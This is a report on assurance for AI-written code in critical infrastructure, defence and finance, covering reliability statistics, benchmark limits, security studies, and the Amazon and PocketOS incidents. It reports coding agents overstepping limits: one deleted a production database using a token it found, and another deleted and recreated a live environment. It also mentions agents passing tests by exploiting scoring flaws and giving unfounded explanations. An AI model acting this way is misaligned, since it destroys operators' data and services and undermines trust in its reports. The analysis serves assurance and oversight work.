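# Assurance requirements for AI that writes code for critical infrastructure, defence and finance

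## What assurance is and why a successful demonstration does not provide it

Software assurance is the work of establishing trust in a program before people depend on it. It matters most for high-consequence systems, such as flight controls, power stations, payment networks and weapons, whose failure can cause death, a large financial loss or the loss of an essential service. Engineers developed its methods over decades when human programmers wrote the code. AI models now write much of new software, often as coding agents, which can read files, run commands and change code or live systems over many steps.

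A coding agent is easy to demonstrate: someone gives it a task, it produces a program, and the audience sees the right result. Even if the demonstration is honest, the audience learns only that the program worked on the cases shown, with an expert in the room and little at stake. The operator of a power station also needs to know whether it will work in other cases, without an expert present, and when a failure could do serious harm.

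### What the word means

In this report, assurance means justified confidence, backed by evidence others can check, that a system does what it must and avoids what it must not do. NATO's 2010 definition of system assurance, reproduced in SEBoK's *System Assurance (glossary)*, an online reference for systems engineers, is "justified confidence" that a system functions as intended and has no exploitable vulnerabilities. NIST's *software assurance*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency, uses "level of confidence", which is looser because a person can be highly confident for bad reasons. The *Software Assurance Glossary*, an older US government table of definitions, quotes an international security standard whose phrase, "grounds for confidence", is closer to NATO's.

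The NATO and NIST definitions both cover deliberate flaws as well as accidental ones. With human programmers, deliberate flaws mostly came from disloyal employees or compromised suppliers. A coding agent can also introduce them by following hostile instructions in a file it reads.

Assurance can usefully be split into three parts, though the glossaries do not divide it this way. Reliability is how often the system works, and under which conditions. Auditability means that an outsider can reconstruct what changed, who or what changed it, on whose authority and with what checks. Failure handling means detecting a fault, containing it, rolling back to the last known good version, bringing the equipment to a safe state, and handing over to a person who can manage the situation.

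Vendors use "enterprise-grade" for products that supposedly offer all this, but it is a marketing term that no standard defines. Here, enterprise-grade use means live operation in which the system must work repeatedly, leave records, fail safely and have someone answerable for it. Demonstration-grade use requires only that the system work on the cases shown.

### How much code AI writes

Some banks have published the share of their code that AI writes. AI wrote a third of the code that Fifth Third, a US regional lender, released in 2025 and 40% of what it released in the first two months of 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Fifth Third Sees ‘Pretty Remarkable’ AI Ability to Cut Costs* (2026). BNY, which has $562 billion in assets, reported a share of more than 40% for the first quarter of 2026 in its earnings materials, according to American Banker's *BNY CEO says AI is a jobs creator, not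 a destroyer*. By July, BNY's share was roughly half, according to Fortune (2026).

Google's chief executive said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, up from 50% the previous fall, and that engineers approved the results. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) compares that figure with those from several surveys and warns against averaging them, because they measure different things. Respondents to Sonar's *State of Code Developer Survey report* (2026) estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of the code they contributed in 2025. But Sonar surveyed only people who had used AI at work in the past year, so its figure excludes those who hadn't and would have answered zero.

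DX's *AI-authored code has nearly doubled, but so has PR size* uses a narrower definition, code that AI generated without major human rewrites, and reports an average of about 30% across more than 500 organisations in the first quarter of 2026. The figure relies on developers' own estimates. DX concedes that these may be too low if fully autonomous work goes uncounted, or too high if developers exaggerate because they think managers reward AI use. A LeadDev survey of 400 engineers found most teams at 25% or less, with large organisations more cautious than small ones.

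Elsewhere in industry, plans are more common than counts. Cisco, the network equipment maker, plans to replace nearly all its legacy code with AI's help within two years, according to PYMNTS's *2 Engineers, Unlimited Tokens and Cisco’s 98% Rewrite* (2026). There seems to be no public figure for defence, but AI-assisted development is common enough there to have its own rules. The Pentagon's took effect on September 8, 2026, according to Harper's *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (2026). A company-wide percentage also doesn't show whether AI wrote the payment ledger or a script that formats a weekly report.

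### One alarm limit, from draft to live operation

Suppose a water utility has twelve pumps. Each pump's controller, a small industrial computer, sounds an alarm when a bearing reaches 90 °C and stops the pump at 95 °C. After a bearing wears out early, the maintenance engineer asks a coding agent to make the alarm sound at 80 °C instead.

One sentence of instruction is enough for a demonstration, but the operator needs a specification, which states what the software must do. Even for a change to one number, the specification has to settle details such as whether the temperature must stay above 80 °C for some seconds before the alarm sounds, and what should happen when the sensor fails. Someone must also check that the specification describes what the plant needs, which is called validation, and this includes checking whether 80 °C is the right number. If a healthy bearing reaches 82 °C on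 hot afternoons, the alarm will sound each time and the staff will learn to ignore it. An agent can help with validation, for example by going through a year of temperature records. But testing the code against the specification cannot reveal a badly chosen number, because code that uses that number will pass.

The agent's first draft changes 90 to 80, and the program compiles. That would be enough for a demonstration, but a reviewer at the plant also wants traceability, which means recorded links from each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it, and from the code and tests back to the requirement. The backward links are useful with an AI author because they expose changes nobody asked for. If the agent has also tidied up a delay timer a few lines further down, the reviewer can see that the edit isn't linked to any requirement.

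In the demonstration, someone feeds the controller a simulated 81 °C and the alarm lights up. Verification, the check that software meets its specification, also has to cover cases that nobody thought to demonstrate. A broken sensor wire can read as a very low temperature, so that an overheating bearing looks cold. A reading that wobbles around 80 °C can set off the alarm a hundred times an hour. The shutdown at 95 °C has to be checked too. If the agent misread the request and wrote both the code and the tests from that misreading, the tests will pass even though the code is wrong. *Software Assurance Measurement* (Woody and Ellison, 2017) in substance treats validation and verification as successive challenges, first establishing that the requirements and design are right, then that the finished product satisfies them. A demonstration usually leaves the requirements unexamined and checks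 only a sample of the rest.

A short run of successful tests cannot rule out a high failure rate. If software fails in a fraction p of the situations it meets, the chance that it gets through n randomly chosen situations without a failure is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate that a failure-free run leaves open at 95% confidence, which is about 3/n for large n. Twenty successes in a row still leave open a failure rate of nearly 14%, and supporting a claim of fewer than one failure in 10,000 takes about 30,000 failure-free trials. These figures hold only if the trials resemble real operation, and in a demonstration somebody has picked the trials.

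An operator needs to know whether a specific change to a specific controller is right, and the agent's general track record cannot show that. If the agent gets 98 changes in 100 right, a utility that makes a thousand changes should expect about twenty bad ones, and the average does not show which ones they are. Benchmark scores are also averages, and they have other limits.

All of this applies to human programmers too. Woody and Ellison take it as known that software is never free of defects, and cite a US average of 0.75 defects per function point, a unit of how much a program does for its users. The checks exist because people make mistakes, and the operator would still have to check each change made by an AI that made fewer. With an AI, the operator also loses some informal evidence. A colleague can ask a human programmer why the timer is set to three seconds, and the programmer remembers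 or visibly doesn't know. An agent, asked afterwards, may give a plausible reason that played no part in the change.

Yadav (2026), in *AI-assisted code creates new kinds of risk for payment infrastructure*, argues that people can now rewrite payment code faster than they can check its reliability.

When the tests pass in a demonstration, the agent reports that the job is done, and that report is the only record. An operator has to record who asked for the change, which model and version drafted it, what instructions the model was given, and who reviewed and approved the result. The operator also has to keep proof that the file on the controller is the one the reviewer read. A fair test of auditability is whether an investigator could establish all of this two years later, after the engineer has left and the vendor has retired the model.

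Banks have started to decide who is responsible for a code change. Deutsche Bank gives coding assistants to more than 15,000 developers and holds them responsible for the code they commit, according to PYMNTS's *Goldman Benches Its Vibe Coders While BNY Lets Everyone Build* (2026). Goldman Sachs had encouraged bankers and traders to build their own applications, but now restricts the tools largely to engineers and quantitative specialists. Naming a responsible person helps an investigator know whom to ask first, but it is weaker evidence that the person understood the code, especially if there is more of it to read. DX found that pull requests, the bundles of changes developers submit for review, had nearly doubled in size along with AI's share of the code.

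A demonstration tends to end at installation, when the new program loads and people watch the pump run for ten minutes. A careful operator waits until a standby pump can carry the load, changes one controller before the other eleven, and keeps the old program ready, having practised restoring it. The agent has no connection to the controllers because of least privilege, the rule that a person or program gets only the access its task needs.

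Suppose the new program has a fault that makes the controller restart with the alarm switched off after a power cut. A monthly alarm test might detect it. The fault is contained, because only one pump has the new program. Rollback means reloading the old one. The safe state depends on where the pump is, since stopping it is harmless in some places but dangerous where it feeds fire hydrants. The person who takes over has to be on shift and know how to run the pump by hand. Scientific American reports that heavier use of AI goes with more rollbacks of changes already in production. A website may lose a few minutes to a rollback, but at the pumping station, reloading the old program does not repair a ruined bearing.

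### How much evidence, and in what form

This much checking would be excessive for many numbers, so engineers give software an integrity level, a grade that reflects how bad its failure would be and sets how much evidence it needs. If the shutdown at 95 °C works independently and a missed warning would ruin only one of the utility's bearings, the alarm gets a low grade and a light check. If the same alarm is the only protection against a chemical release from an overheated pump, it gets a high grade. The code and the model that wrote it are the same in both plants, so whether the model is good enough to write control software depends on what the software controls. Aviation, car makers and the process industries each have their own grades and their own rules on when a trusted tool may replace a check.

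For the more serious grades, engineers often set out the evidence as an assurance case. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC describe this as a top-level claim about a property of the system, a systematic argument for the claim, and the evidence and explicit assumptions on which the argument rests. For the pump, the claim might be that the controller warns the operator within five seconds whenever a bearing passes 80 °C. The argument would break this into smaller claims: the sensor reads correctly, the controller compares the reading with the limit correctly in every operating mode, and the alarm reaches the control room. Test results, review records and the sensor's calibration certificate would support these claims. One assumption would be that somebody is in the control room. The 2022 edition of the standard, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering*, also lists the context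 that limits a claim and the inferences that lead to it, and gives guidance on presenting uncertainty.

The method has spread widely, and guidance from the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC) covers medical, nuclear, automotive, rail, air, oil and gas, and defence practice. Its great merit is that a critic can challenge a case one step at a time. Its weakness is that a case can have every component in place and still be wrong. The older ISO/IEC edition, for example, sets requirements for the structure of a case but not for the quality of its contents. People who write a case to win approval also tend to look for evidence in its favour, and SCSC's topic papers begin with how to avoid that bias. A language model can draft a fluent, correctly structured case in minutes, so good form is now even weaker evidence that someone has done the work. The evidence has to come from tests, measurements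 and reviewers that do not depend on the model's own account.

### AI as author and AI as component

Everything so far concerns AI that writes ordinary code and has no role after that. People can read the code, test it, prove properties of it and lock it, so the controller runs the same code every day. The old methods of assurance still apply because they examine the finished code.

Assurance is different when the AI is a component, a model that runs inside the system and makes decisions as it operates. In the pumping station, such a model would monitor the temperatures and decide when to warn the staff, so there would be no line of code containing the number 80 for a reviewer to inspect. The same readings might produce different answers on different days, and a vendor update could change the system's behaviour even if the utility had changed nothing. Evidence gathered before launch becomes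 outdated more easily, so assurance depends more on monitoring and on hard limits to what the model can do.

One company can have both AI-written code and AI models in service. At BNY, AI writes about half the code and supports 25% of client onboarding, according to Fortune. TechForge (2026) reported in February that Goldman Sachs planned to use Anthropic's Claude model in trade accounting and client onboarding. In defence, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes a proposal for new reporting requirements on large AI contractors, aimed at commercial models already in use. A rule for models in service does little to settle how to check a program that a model has already written, or vice versa.

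The distinction between writing code and acting in a system can be unclear. Code stays fixed only until the next change, so if an agent rewrites a program every night, its operator has a new product to assure each day. An agent that can also install what it writes, or run commands on a live system, is already acting inside that system, whatever its official role.

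## What benchmark scores show about AI-written code and what they leave out

The usual evidence that an AI model can program is its score on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with automatic scoring. The model typically has to write or repair a program, and its answer is marked pass or fail using hidden tests. By June 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 passed 95% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, the best-known coding benchmark, according to Digital Applied (2026). An operator needs to know how many tries the model had, what the tests could detect, and how closely the tasks resemble the operator's own work before using such a score to support a claim about software for a bank or a power station.

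### One success in eight, or eight out of eight

Researchers summarise repeated attempts with two measures that look almost identical in print. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts passes the tests. Chen and colleagues made it the standard measure for code, according to *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026). Pass^k is the probability that all k attempts pass. If every attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

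pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k, and pass^k = p^k.

For an agent that succeeds 90% of the time, eight tries give a pass@k of almost 100% and a pass^k of 43%.

Pass@k makes sense when somebody can reliably pick out the good attempt. A mathematician with a proof checker can let a model try eight times and easily discard seven failures. Most programmers have no such checker, and if the tests miss a fault, nobody knows which of the eight programs to keep. Pass^k suits an agent that does the same job every night without supervision.

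An average score also doesn't show how failures are spread across tasks. Suppose one agent has a 90% chance of succeeding each time it attempts any task, while another always succeeds on 90% of tasks and always fails on the rest. Both score 90%. If each task is run eight times, the first agent can be expected to succeed every time on only 43% of tasks, compared with 90% for the second. The second is much easier to manage, because staff can learn which tasks not to give it.

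Small failure rates add up over a long series of changes. If each change has a 99% chance of being sound, the chance that 200 independent changes are all sound is 0.99^200, or 13%. For a 95% chance that all 200 are sound, an agent could make only about one bad change in 3,900.

### What a clean test record supports

Statisticians call the bound of 3/n for n failure-free trials the rule of three. It comes from solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05, where p is now the failure rate. Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

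Completing 500 tasks without a failure supports only the claim that the failure rate is below 0.6%. If one of the 500 fails, the bound rises to about 0.95%. Repairing the fault doesn't restore the 0.6% bound, because the repaired program is a new program and its count of trials starts again at zero. If an agent completes 500 different tasks, the result bounds the chance that it fails the next task of the same kind. It is weak evidence of how reliable each of the 500 programs is, because each may have run only a few times.

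The same reasoning applies to running time. If failures occur at a constant rate λ, the chance of t hours without one is e^(−λt), which falls to 5% when λt is about 3. Showing a rate of one failure in a billion hours, the limit in aviation for catastrophic failures, would therefore take about three billion failure-free hours. That is roughly 340,000 years of continuous running for one machine, or 340 years for a thousand machines. In 1993, Ricky Butler and George Finelli argued that testing cannot establish rates this low, as did Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini. Faster computers help only if engineers can simulate the real conditions accurately.

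Even these modest bounds assume that the trials are independent, that they reflect real use, and that the tester notices every failure. All three assumptions can fail for AI-written code. One misreading of a requirement can affect fifty related cases, so their results are not independent. Benchmark tasks are tidier than a company's own code, and a model may have seen their solutions in training. A test suite detects only what its author thought to check, and a model can sometimes pass by exploiting a flaw in the scoring.

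### A proposal to certify by sampling

Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose a statistical certificate for AI systems. They object that the EU's AI Act and NIST's risk framework call for evidence of safety but set no acceptable failure rate. In their scheme, a public authority sets that rate and the range of conditions in which it must hold. The developer then samples the finished system's behaviour to show that its failure rate is below the limit. The scheme is meant for neural networks that run inside a product, such as the camera system behind a car's emergency brake, not code written by a model, but it is still a useful test of how far sampling can go.

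The sampling tool RoMA takes one photograph of a pedestrian and makes many slightly altered copies, for example with glare or sensor noise. For each copy, it records the network's confidence in the most likely wrong answer. If those scores follow a bell curve, with or without rescaling, RoMA uses the curve to calculate how often the network would choose a wrong answer. An extension, gRoMA, repeats this for many photographs, averages the results, and adds a margin from Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far a sample average can stray from the true average.

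Levy and Perl use aviation's failure limit of one in a billion as their example, which their method cannot reach in practice. Under Hoeffding's inequality, the chance of underestimating the true average by more than t is at most e^(−2nt²), where n is the number of photographs. With t = 10⁻⁹ and 99% confidence, n is about 2.3 × 10¹⁸. A computer that processed a million photographs a second would need about 73,000 years. Levy and Perl note that a developer can calculate the sample size in advance, but they don't do the calculation. Simply counting failures would need far fewer trials, since 4.6 billion without a failure support the same bound at the same confidence. Levy and Perl also state the limit per hour of operation, but their tool measures failures per image, and a camera taking 30 images a second takes 108,000 in an hour.

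Another weakness is the assumption that scores follow a bell curve. A one-in-a-billion event lies about six standard deviations from the middle, where a sample of ordinary size has no points, so the estimate is reliable only if the curve still fits there. In one check on a language model, RoMA put the share of correct answers at 94.44%, and exhaustive counting gave 94.61%. That error of 0.17 percentage points is small for a failure rate near 5%, but it is more than a million times the proposed limit. When the researchers added random typing errors to a language model's input, the scores often did not follow a bell curve. Levy and Perl accept that no certificate is possible in such cases. They also give no measurements in their braking example.

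Someone with authority should set the tolerable failure rate before testing starts. For example, before an AI agent drafts any code for a pump alarm, a water utility could write down how many missed warnings a year it can accept.

### Code that passes the tests and code that maintainers accept

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 reported problems from 12 open-source Python projects. An AI agent is given each report and the project's code, and must write a patch that fixes the problem. OpenAI argued in February 2026 that the benchmark no longer measures the ability of leading models, because its tests have faults and the models may have seen the answers in training (Baker, 2026, *Passing tests are not enough*). Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, now labels its *SWE-bench Verified* page "Flawed".

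The clearest evidence on what SWE-bench's tests miss comes from *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI agents. Four active maintainers of three SWE-bench projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest), who decide what enters a project's main code, reviewed 296 AI-written patches covering 95 problems. They reviewed the patches in the usual way on GitHub, without knowing whether a human or an AI had written them. METR mixed in 47 human patches that the projects had accepted years earlier.

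The maintainers accepted only 68% of those human patches. METR used this figure to account for variation among reviewers, dividing the AI acceptance rates by it, so that a raw rate of 34% becomes 50%. After this adjustment, the automatic score was on average 24 percentage points higher than the acceptance rate, compared with 35 points before it. Even after allowing for disagreement among reviewers, maintainers would not have accepted roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests.

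Some rejected patches were verbose or ignored the project's conventions, which makes code harder to maintain but not necessarily dangerous. Others broke something elsewhere in the project, or didn't fix the reported problem even though the tests passed. These faults matter most for a pump controller, because a test suite that misses them can't establish that the failure rate is below a given limit.

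METR acknowledges several limits to the study. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human programmers usually revise their work after a first review, and METR thinks better prompting could solve many of the problems. The reviewers lacked the automatic checks they normally use, but they also ignored missing tests, which favoured the AI. The repairs were small, averaging about 17 changed lines in the human versions. The newest of the five models was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. METR also found that acceptance was improving more slowly than test scores, but that result largely disappears when the analysis includes only the leading model at each date.

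Results for newer models come mostly from companies. Cognition, which sells a coding agent called Devin, had more than 20 open-source maintainers help write the grading criteria for its own benchmark, FrontierCode. Some criteria cover faults that would stop a maintainer from accepting the change, which Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* calls blockers. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026) reports scores of 45.5% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 42.8% for GPT-6 Astra. The same models scored 54.6% and 53.3% on version 1.1, which had smaller tasks and less demanding criteria. A solution that fails any blocker gets zero and the rest get partial credit, so these scores are not the percentage of patches that were acceptable. For version 1.1, Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes the score as an average over five attempts.

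Testing on private code avoids the risk that a model has already seen the answers. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) describes tests on codebases licensed from companies, with tasks such as correcting bills and calculating taxes. The best of eight combinations of model and software, Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code, succeeded in 38.8% of its attempts. The test has 640 runs but only ten tasks, so a different ten could easily change the figure. The scoring standard matters as much as the choice of tasks. On a Snorkel AI benchmark that tracks a codebase's quality over successive changes, GPT-6 Astra solved 69% of the stages on the "core" measure and 16% on the "strict" one.

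A maintainer's approval is also evidence that a change works, but not proof. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined changes that coding agents wrote to make programs faster. Of 30 accepted changes, 18 delivered the improvement and nine gave no significant gain or made things worse. In 17 of 28 cases, the tests that came with the change also passed on the old, slow code, so they could not have shown that the change worked. Even a careful reviewer may be unable to tell whether a patch makes a program faster without running it.

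### The same task five times

A benchmark score usually comes from one run of each task. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses ideas from aviation, nuclear power and car engineering to measure what a single run leaves out. The Princeton team tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the newest being GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They ran every task five times and calculated twelve measures of consistency, robustness, predictability and safety.

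Consistency measures how similarly an agent behaves each time it runs the same task under identical conditions. For each task, Rabanser and colleagues take the share of successful runs, p, and calculate (2p − 1)². Five successes out of five give 1, four give 0.36, and three give 0.04. Five failures also give 1, so the score means little without the success rate. The other consistency measures compare the agent's actions, their order, and the time and money each run takes.

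To test robustness, the team made the agent's tools fail 20% of the time, changed the format of its data, and rephrased its instructions without changing their meaning. Most models performed well despite the tool failures and new formats, but many did worse when the instructions were rephrased. With a coding agent, two engineers who ask for the same alarm limit in different words might therefore get different programs.

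Predictability is whether a user can learn anything from the agent's stated confidence. A well-calibrated agent succeeds on about 80% of the tasks where it claims 80% confidence. But an agent that claims 80% confidence on every task and succeeds on 80% of them is perfectly calibrated, and its confidence still doesn't help a user find the wrong answers. That takes discrimination, which is the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. Calibration had improved noticeably in recent models, while discrimination had improved on one benchmark but not on the other, where some of the newest models did worse. An operator with too much code to read would like the agent to point out its doubtful changes, which requires good discrimination.

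Rabanser and colleagues define safety narrowly, combining how often an agent breaks a rule with how much harm results. They leave it out of the overall reliability score because an average would hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a disaster the other 1%. The newest models broke far fewer rules, and the most common violation was a wrong charge or refund.

Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose much faster than overall reliability. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench, a simulation of airline customer service, and hardly at all on GAIA, a set of 165 research and file-handling tasks. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can do the same job in more ways. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, so the study used only the other 26. The faulty answer key had marked some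 correct work as wrong, which made agents look more overconfident than they were.

Neither benchmark is about writing code, and the study predates the models of late 2026. *Beyond Pass@k*, a 2026 paper, applies a similar approach to three coding agents, but it relies on largely synthetic data and doesn't offer a firm ranking. Inconsistency also matters less for code than for customer service, because five runs may produce five different programs but the operator installs only one. Rabanser and colleagues want stricter reliability requirements for more autonomous agents, whose output takes effect without review.

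### Code that works and still lets an attacker in

Random trials are a weak test of security, because an attacker looks for the one input that fails. Researchers therefore grade generated code with functional tests, which check that it does its job, and by attacking the running program. BaxBench and SusVibes, two benchmarks from 2025, use both methods, and newer benchmarks cover more programming languages and kinds of flaw.

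*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) turns 150 real vulnerabilities into 450 coding tasks in seven languages. Each vulnerability yields three tasks, in which the code around it is removed and an agent has to rewrite a function, a whole file or a large part of the project. The instructions describe what the code should do but do not mention security. The six models tested were Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GLM-5.3, Qwen3.8-Max, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K3.

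Between 74% and 91% of the programs worked, depending on the model. The best model, Claude Fable 5, wrote code that both worked and withstood the attacks on 25.1% of tasks, and the worst did so on 16.4%. The best model avoided only 12% of the vulnerabilities in all three versions of the task. In one case, Kimi-K3 wrote a program to import archived files, tested it with 33 checks of its own and fixed a bug it found. The program passed all 14 functional tests but failed all four security tests, because it used a file reader that follows instructions hidden in the files. Two other models used the safe version of the same reader.

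The models did best on memory errors, such as writing past the end of a buffer, where about a third of attempts were both working and secure. They almost never succeeded when safety depended on an unstated policy. The pooled success rate was 0.7% when the policy covered which data a reply may reveal, and 2.4% when it covered which internal addresses a server must refuse to contact. A programmer can see from the code that a buffer needs a length check, but has to know the organisation's policy to decide what a reply should withhold, so a bank would have to state that policy in its specification.

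When Wu and colleagues added one sentence to the prompt asking for secure code, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 24.7% to 46.2%, two other models gained 16 to 17 points, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro barely changed. Most programs remained insecure, and the unstated policies remained the weakest area.

Every task contains a place where a serious mistake is possible, and the selection favoured difficult cases, so the 25% does not estimate how much AI-written code is secure in general. Members of Alibaba's Qwen team helped to write the paper, and their model drafted the specifications and helped to write tests. This is a possible conflict of interest, though the model ranked in the middle of the models tested. Endor Labs, which sells software-security tools, reports similar numbers in its *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark*. The benchmark's best result for secure code, from the Cursor agent with GPT-5.5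 in April 2026, was 24.0%, against 84.9% for code that worked.

The existing code in a project can affect the security of new code as much as the choice of model does. Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, gave agents identical tasks in real C and C++ projects and changed only the security of similar code elsewhere in the project. They prepared 20 pairs of project versions and ran each version five times. In one pair, the code to be written needed a check on the size of its data, and a neighbouring file contained that check in only one version. GPT-5.6 Sol read the neighbouring file and included the check only when the file did.

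GPT-5.6 Sol's programs built successfully and resisted the known attack 91% of the time when nearby code was secure and 42% of the time when it was insecure. The rate fell for all five models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, by an average of 35 points. The average drop was only 3.4 points when agents wrote a new web application beside insecure ones that it didn't depend on. Telling agents to follow the project's existing style widened the gap in the C and C++ projects, and warning them about copied bugs narrowed it but didn't eliminate it.

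The experiment shows that the same model can look safe in one codebase and unsafe in another, so a benchmark score is an unreliable forecast for an old codebase. The exact percentages may not carry over, because the projects were public and the experiment used a single known attack. A bank or utility would need trials in its own code.

Sun and colleagues also asked three of the models to review the vulnerable code they had just written. GPT-6 Astra identified the flaw in 76% of cases and Claude Opus 5.5 in 64%. When first submitting the code, GPT-6 Astra had never warned of the flaw, and Claude Opus 5.5 had warned of it in only 12% of cases. A separate review step is therefore worthwhile and takes little effort, even if the same model does the review, but it would still miss roughly a quarter to a third of these flaws.

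### The comparison with human programmers

Human code fails these tests too. Developers had shipped all 150 flaws that Wu and colleagues used, and METR's reviewers rejected almost a third of the human patches that their own projects had previously accepted. An organisation choosing between an agent and a programmer needs to know which makes more mistakes, which it can't tell from the agent's failure rate alone.

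Good comparisons between AI and human programmers are scarce. Wu and colleagues did not ask human programmers to attempt their tasks under the same conditions, so nobody knows whether a competent team would beat 25% with instructions that never mention security. METR compared finished human patches with first attempts by AI, and it warns against reading the result as a contest. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) reports that early research found security vulnerabilities in about 40% of completions from GitHub's Copilot assistant in risky situations, and that later studies of programmers using such tools had partly conflicting results. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* cites another study that did not show AI code to be worse than human code.

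AI compares more favourably with people at writing tests. *The Quality of Claude AI-authored Python Tests Is Not Weaker Than Human-authored* (2026) compares Claude's tests with two collections of human-written tests, using four methods that include planting faults in a program to see whether the tests detect them. Claude's tests were broadly as good on all four. If that holds elsewhere, a utility has little reason to reject a test because an AI wrote it, though it still needs tests that aren't based on the same misreading of the requirement as the code.

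AI may also repeat a mistake more widely than human programmers do. Programmers share habits and textbooks, but thousands of organisations now use the same few models. Asking a different model to check the work helps less than it would if the models' failures were unrelated. In the experiment by Wu and colleagues, at least one of the six models produced secure, working code on 44% of the tasks, compared with the two-thirds or more expected if their failures had been unrelated. All six failed on the other 56%, so an operator who replaced one of these models with another would often have got a different program with the same kind of security flaw.

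## Coding agents with access to live systems at Amazon and PocketOS

An operator can reject a bad program before installing it, but when a coding agent has access to a live system, its mistakes take effect immediately. The agent can also do harm without writing any software, for example by deleting a database. Between December 2025 and April 2026, AI tools played a part in failures at Amazon and at PocketOS, a small firm that makes booking and payment software for car-rental businesses.

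### Amazon's December outage

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, has a tool called Cost Explorer that shows customers what they are spending. Amazon and its critics agree that the tool failed in one region in mainland China in mid-December 2025, after engineers used Kiro, Amazon's coding agent.

Four people gave the details to the Financial Times. According to GeekWire's summary of the report, engineers had allowed Kiro to make changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment", meaning the setup in which the service ran. The interruption lasted 13 hours. A senior AWS employee said engineers had let the agent work without human intervention, and called such outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

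Amazon blamed "user error", specifically a misconfigured role (a named set of permissions). It said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action, and that no customer had enquired about the interruption. According to Gizmodo, the company told the Financial Times that the involvement of AI was a "coincidence". LeadDev's *High-profile AWS outages highlight the risks of AI agents* (2026) reports that Amazon also said Kiro asks for authorisation before acting and had broader permissions than the engineers expected.

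In its statement, Amazon called the interruption brief without giving its length, and neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro deleted anything. AWS never published its internal report on the cause, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*, so anonymous sources are still the only evidence for the deletion and the 13-hour duration. Amazon called the newspaper's claim of a second AWS outage "entirely false", but a spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event had taken place elsewhere in Amazon.

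### The retail outages in March

On March 5, 2026, Amazon's shopping site failed for six hours, and customers could not check out, see prices or open their accounts. Amazon attributed the failure to "a software code deployment", according to Fortune (2026). The outage was one of four high-severity incidents in a week.

The critics' case rests on an internal document Amazon prepared for a March 10 meeting. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* that an early version named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents going back to the third quarter of 2025. Someone deleted the phrase before the meeting, but the Financial Times saw both versions. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge, also wrote that safeguards for generative AI were not yet fully established, and promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical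 parts of the site.

Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and none involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon says the cause was "unrelated to AI" and that its systems let a user error spread further than it should have.

Both accounts could be accurate, because Amazon's denial covers about a week of outages and the deleted phrase covered a pattern over several months. Outsiders can't tell whether the deletion corrected a mistake or hid an embarrassment. But "unrelated to AI" is hard to accept even on Amazon's own facts, because the tool's bad advice helps explain why the engineer made the error, even though weak containment explains why it did so much damage.

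The two sides also disagree about what Amazon changed. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* reports that junior and mid-level engineers now need a senior colleague's approval for AI-assisted changes, but Amazon denies introducing this rule. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* describes temporary restrictions on about 335 critical retail systems. Amazon could have tightened the rules for all changes to those systems without adding one specifically for AI.

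### Nine seconds at PocketOS

The PocketOS incident is better documented because both PocketOS and its cloud provider, Railway, published accounts. PocketOS's founder published the first account the day after the deletion (Crane, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*).

On April 24, 2026, the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes. The agent found that its login details didn't match and decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume. It searched for an access token, which works like a password for programs, and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage its web addresses. The agent used it to send Railway a single delete command, which erased the production database, the live database customers relied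 on, within nine seconds.

Railway kept the volume's ordinary backups in the same volume, so the deletion erased them too. The latest backup that PocketOS could recover was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings, and Crane spent the day rebuilding reservations from payment records, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't say whether it could recover the data. By April 27 it had recovered the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026).

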